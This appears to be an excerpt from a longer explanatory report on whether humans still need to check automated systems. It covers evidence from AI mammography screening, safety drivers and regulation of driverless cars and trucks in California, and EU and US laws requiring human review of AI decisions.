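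Software to help radiologists read mammograms had existed for decades, but modern AI made it plausible that a program could replace one of the readers. In *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, a 2021 review for the UK's screening advisers, Freeman and colleagues found that 34 of the 36 AI systems in three large comparisons were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. These accuracy measurements made a strong case at the time for keeping the second reader.

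Radiologists made no threat like the firemen's threat to strike. They were in short supply, so a specialist who gave up some second readings had plenty of other work. Kristina Lång, a breast radiologist at Lund University, led the largest randomised test of whether the second reading was still necessary.

Her trial, called MASAI, took place at four screening sites in southern Sweden in 2021 and 2022. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI program called Transpara first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The researchers expected about one mammogram in ten to get the top score. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk mammograms the program also marked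 suspicious areas. A radiologist always made the final decision.

The trial's main purpose was to compare *interval cancers*, cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Some of these grow quickly after the mammogram, but others were already visible on it and the radiologists missed them. If dropping the second reader were dangerous, interval cancers should increase, so the researchers followed the women for two years. They decided in advance to accept the new method only if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%.

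Hernström, Lång and colleagues published the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers, Lång and colleagues published the interval cancer results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| Result | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
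| Healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers with hardly any more false alarms. It also had 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain this. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside the limit the researchers had set. The trial therefore showed that the new method was not much worse at preventing interval cancers and may have been better. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59.

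The extra cancers found at screening are good news only if finding them early helps. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more, of which 53 were invasive and 23 had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Many of the 76 would probably have turned up at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case she had treatment she did not need. Later screening rounds should help show how many there were of each kind.

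The trial also doesn't show whether the second reader had become useless, because it gave radiologists the program's scores and marks at the same time as it removed most second readings. Two radiologists with the same program might have found still more cancers, at a much higher cost. All the results come from one AI system in one part of Sweden, used by mostly experienced radiologists. A screening programme with different equipment or less experienced staff would need to check its own results.

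Even with these limits, this is much better evidence about removing a second person than the railways or airlines had. The researchers compared similar women, counted the harm they were worried about and said beforehand how much would be too much. They also kept the second reader for the mammograms with the highest scores. The 1963 railway award also kept a second person in a tenth of cases, but it relied on union officials to choose those cases.

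Denmark's Capital Region began using a similar system in November 2021 without waiting for trial results, with only one radiologist reading the mammograms that the software rated as likely to be normal. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen and colleagues, 2024) found that radiologists there did a third less reading and detected more cancers than before. The study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed, but its results are consistent with those of the Swedish trial.

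### When the program is wrong

A radiologist reading alone with AI might read a mammogram less carefully when the program gives it a low score. This automation bias could be worse without a colleague to notice any mistakes.

Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and gave them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment shows that expertise is only a partial defence, although real screening software would not be wrong so often and no patient's health depended on the answers.

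A bias of this size can coexist with a large overall benefit. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to decide from MRI scans of 200 knees whether a particular ligament was torn. Each clinician worked both with and without AI, in a randomised crossover design, so the researchers could see when the program corrected or misled them. With AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. But the study attributed 45.5% of the remaining errors to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of experience.

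Per thousand diagnoses, that means about 128 errors without AI and 36 with it. About 16 of those 36 came from following the program when it was wrong. A hospital that counted only the errors caused by AI might reject a tool that prevented most mistakes. Tracking those errors alongside overall accuracy could help it find the ones it could still prevent.

Wang and colleagues suggested hiding the program's answer when it was most likely to mislead, so that clinicians would have to make their own judgment in the cases where it was most useful. They estimated from their existing results that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not test the method on a new group of clinicians. The Swedish trial instead added a second radiologist for its riskiest cases. Its count of interval cancers included any that a radiologist missed because of a reassuring score, so any automation bias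 did not produce a large increase in missed cancers.

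## Safety drivers in automated cars and trucks

A *safety driver* sits at the wheel of an automated vehicle during testing and takes over when the software goes wrong. The vehicle drives without needing the driver's approval for each action, so the safety driver is on the loop. Safety drivers may have nothing to decide for weeks, whereas a radiologist has to decide something about every mammogram, even when a program has already scored it.

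The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the driver to watch the road, supervise both the vehicle and its software, and be able to take control immediately. The job gets harder as the software improves. Someone who covers 100 miles a day in a car that makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles will wait about 100 working days for it, and may then have only a second or two to react.

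### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

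ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* recounts that the car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. In that time the car covered more than 300 feet, nearly twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop from that speed. A person might not have seen her so early in the dark, however. The software never properly identified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez was looking at her phone. According to the NTSB, she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

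Uber had made the car unusually dependent on its safety driver. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the company had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and had prevented its own software from braking hard immediately. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. Marc Green, an expert on human perception, disagrees with this ranking. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble.

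Green is right that Uber should have expected Vasquez's attention to lapse, but watching a phone throughout the trip goes beyond a lapse. Uber could have caught it, because a camera in the car recorded her, but supervisors rarely looked at such recordings. Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez had failed in the corrective role but still filled the accountability role, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023 and receiving three years' probation.

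California now requires test drivers to have a good driving record and training in the software and defensive driving. Truck test drivers must also obey the legal limits on working hours and take drug and alcohol tests. But the sections of the regulations on test drivers do not require anyone to measure the drivers' attention. A company must tell the DMV how it will prevent fatigue among people who drive its cars remotely, though those sections do not require it to do the same for the person in the driver's seat of a test car.

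Until this year, companies had to report every time a test driver, or the car itself, switched off the automated mode. California's DMV has abandoned these counts because they mixed dangerous failures with routine precautions. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies must now report only cases where a driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. The new figures should be more useful, though the company has to judge which cases qualify. Neither count shows the share of mistakes that drivers catch, because a mistake the driver misses is recorded only if it causes a crash or some other reportable event.

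### Three stages in California

California lets a company earn, in stages, the right to remove its safety driver. The DMV revised these stages on 28 April 2026.

| Stage | Person in the driver's seat | Cars must first complete | Heavy trucks must first complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | Trials in controlled conditions | Trials in controlled conditions |
| Testing without a driver | No | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver |
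| Driverless commercial service | No | Another 50,000 miles without one | Another 500,000 miles without one |

A heavy truck, meaning one rated above 10,000 pounds when loaded, can complete up to 400,000 of its test miles at each stage in other states. Companies cannot charge passengers during testing, and a robotaxi service needs separate permission from the state's utilities regulator.

At every stage the company must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. To test without a driver, it must also report its mileage and the past year's system failures, collisions and sudden braking. It must have a communication link to the vehicle and a telephone line that staff answer within 30 seconds when the emergency services call. For driverless commercial service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous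 Vehicles* also requires a report on vehicles that stopped in traffic and could not continue by themselves.

The mileage requirement for cars is too low to demonstrate safety. An average American car is in roughly three police-reported crashes per million miles. An automated car that crashed three times as often would still have about a 60% chance of completing the required 50,000 miles without a crash. The requirement for trucks is ten times higher, which would probably be enough to reveal a difference that large.

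The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case and the DMV's opinion of it. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The rules specify how many miles a company must drive but not how many crashes would disqualify it.

The permission covers only the conditions in which the company has tested. A company that wants to change certain conditions, even the days its vehicles run, must apply again. A car then needs at least 25,000 more test miles, and a heavy truck needs 250,000 more. This requirement should prevent the mistake of the invented town that tested its parking cameras in a dry summer and dismissed the clerk before winter.

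The DMV can also move a company back to an earlier stage. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers but let it continue testing with safety drivers.

California's 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, its speed, where it drives or in what weather (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). On 17 November the DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Under the rules, the term applies only when severe injury is substantially likely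 if the DMV waits for an investigation to finish. A regulator that can act this quickly on one type of road has less reason to require a safety driver on all roads.

### How safe are cars without a driver?

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, cites the company's figure of 200 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel by February 2026.

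Two studies led by Kristofer Kusano of Waymo compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both. In the first study, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. The second study covered 56.7 million miles and compared 11 types of crash separately. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

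People do not report every minor crash to the police, but Waymo has to report its own to the federal government. The researchers' correction for this difference is an estimate. Di Lillo and colleagues, working with the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, avoided part of the problem by counting insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers in the same areas. The reductions were similar, at 86% and 90%, when compared with newer human-driven cars that had modern safety equipment.

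The last figure is based on only two injury claims for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 26. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Waymo also does not control the count, since a claim depends on an injured person coming forward. A study of this size with no Waymo employees among its authors would still be better evidence.

Deaths are harder to compare. At the average American rate, two or three people would die in 200 million miles of driving, so one fatal crash more or less would change the result a great deal.

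These studies also provide little evidence about freeways, because Waymo began carrying the public on freeways only in November 2025. Even if the company has an excellent record on city streets, it could still have deserved the ban it received a year later.

The studies also don't compare a driverless Waymo with the same car plus a safety driver, which is the comparison a lawmaker needs when deciding whether to require one. The types of crash give some indication of how much a safety driver would help, since a person at the wheel might prevent the car from hitting a cyclist but can do little when another driver runs into it from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes for driverless and human-driven cars between 2021 and 2024. It measures each type as a share of all crashes, which can mislead because a type's share can rise even when the number of those crashes stays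 the same. If a fleet had 50 intersection crashes and 50 rear-end crashes, and intersection crashes fell to 5, rear-end crashes would rise from half the total to about nine-tenths.

Current evidence makes it hard to justify requiring a safety driver in every Waymo on city streets, but it does not support removing the driver from trucks or other companies' cars.

### The campaign to keep somebody in the truck

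California banned automated trucks over 10,000 pounds for about a decade, and their developers went to other states. The DMV's new rules ended the ban in April 2026. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies allowed to test.

The rules bar driverless trucks from streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the street is on a direct route to a depot or similar site. The DMV's reason is the complexity of places such as residential neighbourhoods and school zones. The rules also exclude removal vans and trucks carrying oversize loads, bulk liquids or hazardous goods that require a warning placard.

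The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, had wanted a person in every heavy automated truck. The legislature passed bills by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry to require this in 2023 and 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, saying in 2023 that the DMV already had enough authority. Under the 2023 bill, the DMV would have reported on safety and trucking jobs after at least five years of testing, and legislators would have held a hearing before any truck could run without its operator.

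Aguiar-Curry tried again in 2025 with AB 33, which covered automated vehicles delivering goods to homes and businesses. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7, according to the Office of Cecilia Aguiar-Curry (2025). In September a senator had it moved to the inactive file (LegiScan, *CA AB33*, 2025).

Her safety argument drew on driverless cars in San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reported her saying that they had stopped suddenly, blocked emergency vehicles, and driven through emergency scenes and into downed wires. This is a stronger case for keeping a person aboard than the hope that somebody will stay vigilant for months, because even someone who was half asleep when the truck stopped could still wake up and move it out of a fire engine's way.

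Teamsters California (2026) called driverless trucks "an existential threat to the livelihoods" of its members, and also warned about 80,000-pound vehicles travelling at freeway speeds. It cited a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a person in all self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles. Crootof and colleagues complained that people disguise the warm-body role as error correction, but the union openly argues for a human both to protect jobs and to correct errors.

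In August 2026 the union sued the DMV for adopting the truck rules without the economic study that California requires for major regulations. The threshold is $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million and expected no job losses, while the union put the direct costs alone at almost $288 million. Part of the union's total is money that truck companies would choose to invest, but benefits also count toward the threshold. The union also says that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 jobs. The DMV's forecast of no job losses is hard to believe over the long run, since companies are building the trucks largely to replace drivers.

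William Hall, who owns a trucking firm at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 that the biggest problem for any trucking company was finding drivers, keeping them and "keeping them out of accidents" (*California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*). Daniel Goff of Kodiak said that California's new rules let innovation proceed under strong state oversight (CCJ, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*).

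Limits on working hours give the companies another reason to want no operator aboard. Federal law lets a trucker drive for 11 hours before a long rest, but Aurora has shown that its truck can drive 1,000 miles without a driver, which takes about 16 hours at highway speeds. If an operator had to be aboard and obey the same limits, the truck would have to stop when the operator did or carry a second one. Motorists in 1896 similarly complained that an attendant held a car to walking pace.

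Business partners can also ask for a human escort. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which had built the truck. No law required this observer, who would not drive, and Aurora said the truck did not need one. If Aurora was right, the observer was ceremonial from the first day.

Other places have been slower to allow vehicles without a human driver. Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in commercial automated vehicles. New York City gave Waymo a testing permit that August on condition that a trained specialist sat at the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow driverless taxis in New York State outside the city, but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

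California may also change its rules. The Teamsters say Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the heavy-truck rules if he became governor, and CalMatters' *Xavier Becerra is California's next governor* (2026) reported his victory in November. If he keeps the promise, the rules will end before there is much evidence from California about whether the trucks need a driver.

### Three triangles on the road

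When a truck breaks down on an American highway, the driver has ten minutes to place three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. On a divided highway, the furthest device goes about 200 feet behind the truck, slightly more than the sixty yards that the flag carrier of 1865 had to keep ahead of the vehicle.

Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks, for a five-year exemption from the warning triangle rule so that they could use flashing beacons on the cab instead (FMCSA, 2023). Business groups supported the request. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *230403 Warning Triangle Exemption Petition FMCSA* (2023) argued that the exemption would help automated freight spread across the country.

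The agency refused the request in December 2024. According to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, it said the companies had not supplied enough data but that Aurora could apply again. The request was also very broad, covering "variants" of the beacons and "other similarly situated companies", according to the FMCSA notice of refusal. A test of one beacon on one truck could not have shown that every variant would work.

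Aurora sued the FMCSA in January 2025, a few months before its planned launch in Texas, according to CDLLife's *Driverless trucking company takes FMCSA to court in war over warning triangles*. Later that year the agency gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use the beacons, and Aurora said it would drop the case, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. Such waivers last at most three months, so Aurora still needed a longer-term solution. In April 2026 the FMCSA sought public comments on a new application for a five-year exemption, which other driverless truck companies could use after notifying the agency.

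The beacons can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to walk along a busy highway. But a triangle 200 feet back can be visible before the truck is, for instance when the truck has stopped just over the top of a hill. At 65 mph, that distance gives an approaching driver about two extra seconds. Edward Fellowes and Sir William Miles had much the same argument in 1865 over how far ahead a man with a warning should walk.

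Unlike the members of Parliament, the agency can settle the matter by experiment. Researchers could park a truck on a straight road, on a bend and beyond a hill, and measure how soon approaching drivers slow down or change lanes with each kind of warning. If the beacons did worse only on bends and beyond hills, the agency could limit the exemption to trucks that can choose a safer place to stop. This approach is possible because the triangles serve one clear purpose, whereas a general rule that a truck must have a person aboard would give researchers nothing so obvious to test.

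### Escorts outside the vehicle

Companies that remove the safety driver sometimes still use an escort. In December 2021 the truck developer TuSimple sent a truck about 80 miles through Arizona with nobody inside. One car drove more than five miles ahead to look for obstacles, another followed with equipment to make the truck stop safely, and police cars went along. When Tesla began carrying some passengers in Austin with nobody in the front seats in January 2026, other Teslas followed at least some of those cars. People in a following car can help after a breakdown, but they have little chance of preventing a sudden collision. They also cost at least as much as a safety driver, so a company can afford them only for a trial.

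Remote staff are cheaper because each can help many vehicles. California distinguishes between *remote drivers*, who steer and brake a vehicle from elsewhere, and *remote assistants*, who give it information or a new instruction, such as which way to go around a blocked lane, while the software continues to drive.

A remote assistant does not have to watch an uneventful road, because the vehicle sends an alert when it needs help. This largely avoids the vigilance problem, but it works only when the software detects that it needs help. Uber's software did not identify the danger in Tempe in time to alert anyone. A safety driver is there partly to catch mistakes that the software doesn't detect, which a remote assistant who waits for an alert cannot do.

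When cars share assistants, a staff large enough for an ordinary day may also be far too small when every car has the same problem. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at about the same time. Some waited in the road for an answer and blocked traffic.

CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) describes the final text of a California law signed that year. The law requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once. They must also send local technicians as soon as they learn of a crash or other incident, or when the emergency services ask for them. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

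A California State Senate analysis describes an earlier version that would have placed remote assistants under the same location rule and set a staffing ratio for passenger services. Waymo had told the US Senate in February that some of its assistants worked in the Philippines. Location matters for jobs, and perhaps for accountability, but a short connection delay matters much less to someone giving advice than to someone steering. A fixed ratio would also have been a poor measure of need, since fleets that need help less often need fewer assistants.

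When the law takes effect in July 2028, companies will have to send the DMV quarterly figures on how quickly their technicians respond, and the DMV will have to publish a summary. California has no comparable figures on how quickly safety drivers notice a mistake.

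## Laws that require a person to review AI decisions

California lets a company remove its safety driver after enough test miles and an acceptable safety case. Laws about AI decisions on jobs, loans and medical treatment rarely have a similar provision. Most require a person to oversee or review the software for as long as it is in use.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, has some of the most detailed requirements. They apply to AI systems the Act classes as *high-risk*. Annex III lists many of these by use, including hiring, education, credit scoring and the administration of justice. The class also includes AI that protects health or safety in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

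### What the overseer must be able to do

Most of Article 14 binds the *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk system. The current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

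Oversight must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. The word "commensurate" would let a provider ease the checks on a system with a long record of safe use, or tighten them on one that acts more independently. But the Act has no scale linking error rates to amounts of oversight, so two providers could draw different conclusions from the same record.

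Article 14 then lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The example in the table is a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants.

| Provision | Ability | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Knowing that it handles foreign qualifications badly, and noticing if it starts rejecting everyone who has one |
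| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering how tempting it is to accept the ranking |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of success or a better score than 80% of applicants |
| 14(4)(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interviewing somebody whom the software ranked last |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting the ranking without losing any applications |

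This is a much clearer job description than the flag carrier had after 1878, but it does not specify whether the recruiter is in the loop or on the loop.

It also concerns what the recruiter is able to do, and she could have all five abilities and still accept every ranking. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak protection, since Laux and Ruschemeier found reason to doubt that warnings are enough to overcome the bias.

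The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of an AI system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. "Support" presumably includes enough time to do the work, but the article sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle.

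An inspector can easily confirm that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but it is much harder to tell whether that person could correct the system, as Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, so he has a commercial interest in saying so, but Langer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Bauer also describes draft Commission guidelines that would close one loophole. Under them, a company could not take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who could not in fact overturn its output.

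### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's log to include their identities.

A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each approves one false match in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only one in 25. But if they both misjudge the same blurred photographs, the figure could stay close to one in five. Making them work separately should help, although both still know that the software has reported a match.

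The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These fields include some of the cases where a second check would be most valuable, because a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A legislature can remove that check without showing that one person catches enough errors. Article 26 still forbids the police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on software that identifies people from recordings.

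### A delay until 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few weeks before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

The official reason for the 2026 delay was that technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were not ready, which made the Act more burdensome than expected. Mondaq's *Recent amendments to the EU AI Act balancing regulation and innovation* also describes sustained pressure from European industry leaders, who feared losing ground to American and Chinese competitors. Neither reason concerns how well human overseers perform. Similarly, the flag carrier stayed in place in 1877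 because of an unsettled question about road authorities.

The new law also reduced the number of systems that will need an overseer. High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts using hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without meeting Article 14. The Red Flag Act had the opposite defect, because its wording covered machines nobody had imagined when Parliament passed it.

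Software in a regulated product no longer counts as a safety component if it only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience. That seems reasonable for a program that saves electricity in a lift, provided convenience and safety are as easy to tell apart in practice as they are on paper. Euronews (2026) reported disagreement over whether the changes as a whole were a sensible correction or "quiet deregulation".

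The Act's review clause, *Article 112*, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the list in Annex III. The Commission must also report on the supervision system by 2 August 2028 and on the whole Act by 2 August 2029, then every four years. The Omnibus postponed the duties but not these deadlines, so the first report is due only eight months after the Annex III duties begin and on the same day the duties for products begin.

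Article 112 requires reports on fines, the resources of national authorities and the number of companies entering the market, but not on how many errors overseers catch. Deployers may also have deleted their logs from the first two months by the time of the first report.

The Commission can remove a use from Annex III if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Removal could end an obsolete oversight requirement, but it would also end the Act's other high-risk requirements for that use. Members of Parliament faced a similar all-or-nothing choice over the attendant in the 1870s.

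### When a human's part is too small to count

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

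The idea of requiring human review came from a 1978 French law and a 1995 European directive. In 1992, while drafting the directive, the European Commission worried that software looked so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to its results and abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias fairly well, but the rule the Commission proposed still relied on a human decision-maker.

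The word "solely" gives organisations an obvious way around Article 22. They can have an employee approve what the software has decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A woman whom the judgment calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

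The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, people in OQ's position could not get their scores explained. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

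The judgment focuses on the company whose software determined the result in practice, rather than on the bank employee. It does not set a test for how much human review is enough. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, notes that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. A court might decide differently if a bank's staff overruled one low score in five.

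Article 22 is about who makes the decision, so a bank that almost always follows the score has in effect left the decision to SCHUFA, however accurate the score is. How often people depart from the software is therefore sensible evidence of who is deciding, although, as with the invented parking clerk, it cannot show whether they are good at catching errors.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the software's warnings. The court considered their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

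Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped this change. The governments agreed on their negotiating position for the wider reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and then had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

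The outcome matters because the AI Act would be a poor substitute for Article 22. Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* points out that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, because it treats AI systems largely as products and relies on regulators to police them. Under the Act, a rejected job applicant can complain to a regulator and may be entitled to an explanation. But if she thinks the recruiter simply accepted the software's ranking, Article 22 gives her a better basis for contesting the decision.

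### American state laws

The United States has no general federal law like Article 14 or Article 22, and the states have mostly legislated one profession or sector at a time. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) divides the state laws and bills into four groups.

The simplest laws only require a person to take part. A 2025 Virginia law forbids important criminal justice decisions without "human involvement". A Kentucky law, also from 2025, makes review of public-sector decisions depend on the level of risk or the use, which is closer to the European approach. Some weaker bills only make companies report whether a person took part. Others excuse a company from disclosing its use of AI if somebody has reviewed the result. Khan warns that under such bills, even a cursory review can become "an escape clause".

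Other bills would give workers the right to reject or change the software's output. The federal Right to Override Act, introduced in 2025, would let health workers overrule a program when they think that is best for the patient. A 2026 California bill would give workers in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have banned performance targets that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations.

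Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a separate California proposal that goes further, requiring real-time monitoring and human approval before AI takes any action in critical infrastructure. A person could reasonably approve a plan to take a power line out of service, but not each adjustment that a system makes within a fraction of a second to keep a grid stable. For such adjustments, the requirement would either prevent automation or reduce approval to a formality. A right to override avoids this difficulty, but it protects the public only if somebody notices the problem in time.

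Other bills would require the reviewer to gather evidence. A 2026 California bill would let employers use software to assist in hiring, firing and promotion, but the human reviewer would have to compile independent evidence about the worker. A Washington bill would require schools to investigate before disciplining a student based on a software prediction. These rules would be easier to enforce than a requirement for "human involvement", because a reviewer who had done the work would have a file to prove it.

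The last group reserves certain tasks for people. An Illinois nursing bill does this for assessments, care plans and decisions to admit or discharge a patient. Khan also includes a 2025 Texas law that bans the use of algorithms to deny health benefits.

Most states let software play a bigger part in insurance decisions than Texas does. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a doctor or another qualified professional to make any insurer's decision to deny, delay or change care on medical grounds. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. In 2026, Washington passed a law requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit.

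The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the state's act. Doctors lose time and income when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, so they had a financial interest in making refusals more expensive. Their patients had an even stronger interest in getting the treatment. The act still lets insurers approve claims automatically, which sensibly puts the cost of review on refusals, the decisions most likely to hurt a patient.

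Laws on AI therapy protect both clients and therapists' work. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy. The state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers, many of whose members are therapists, supported the ban. Licensed professionals may use AI for paperwork but must review and approve any treatment recommendations it produces. Rhode Island followed in 2026 with a law that lets AI support mental health care but not replace therapeutic functions.

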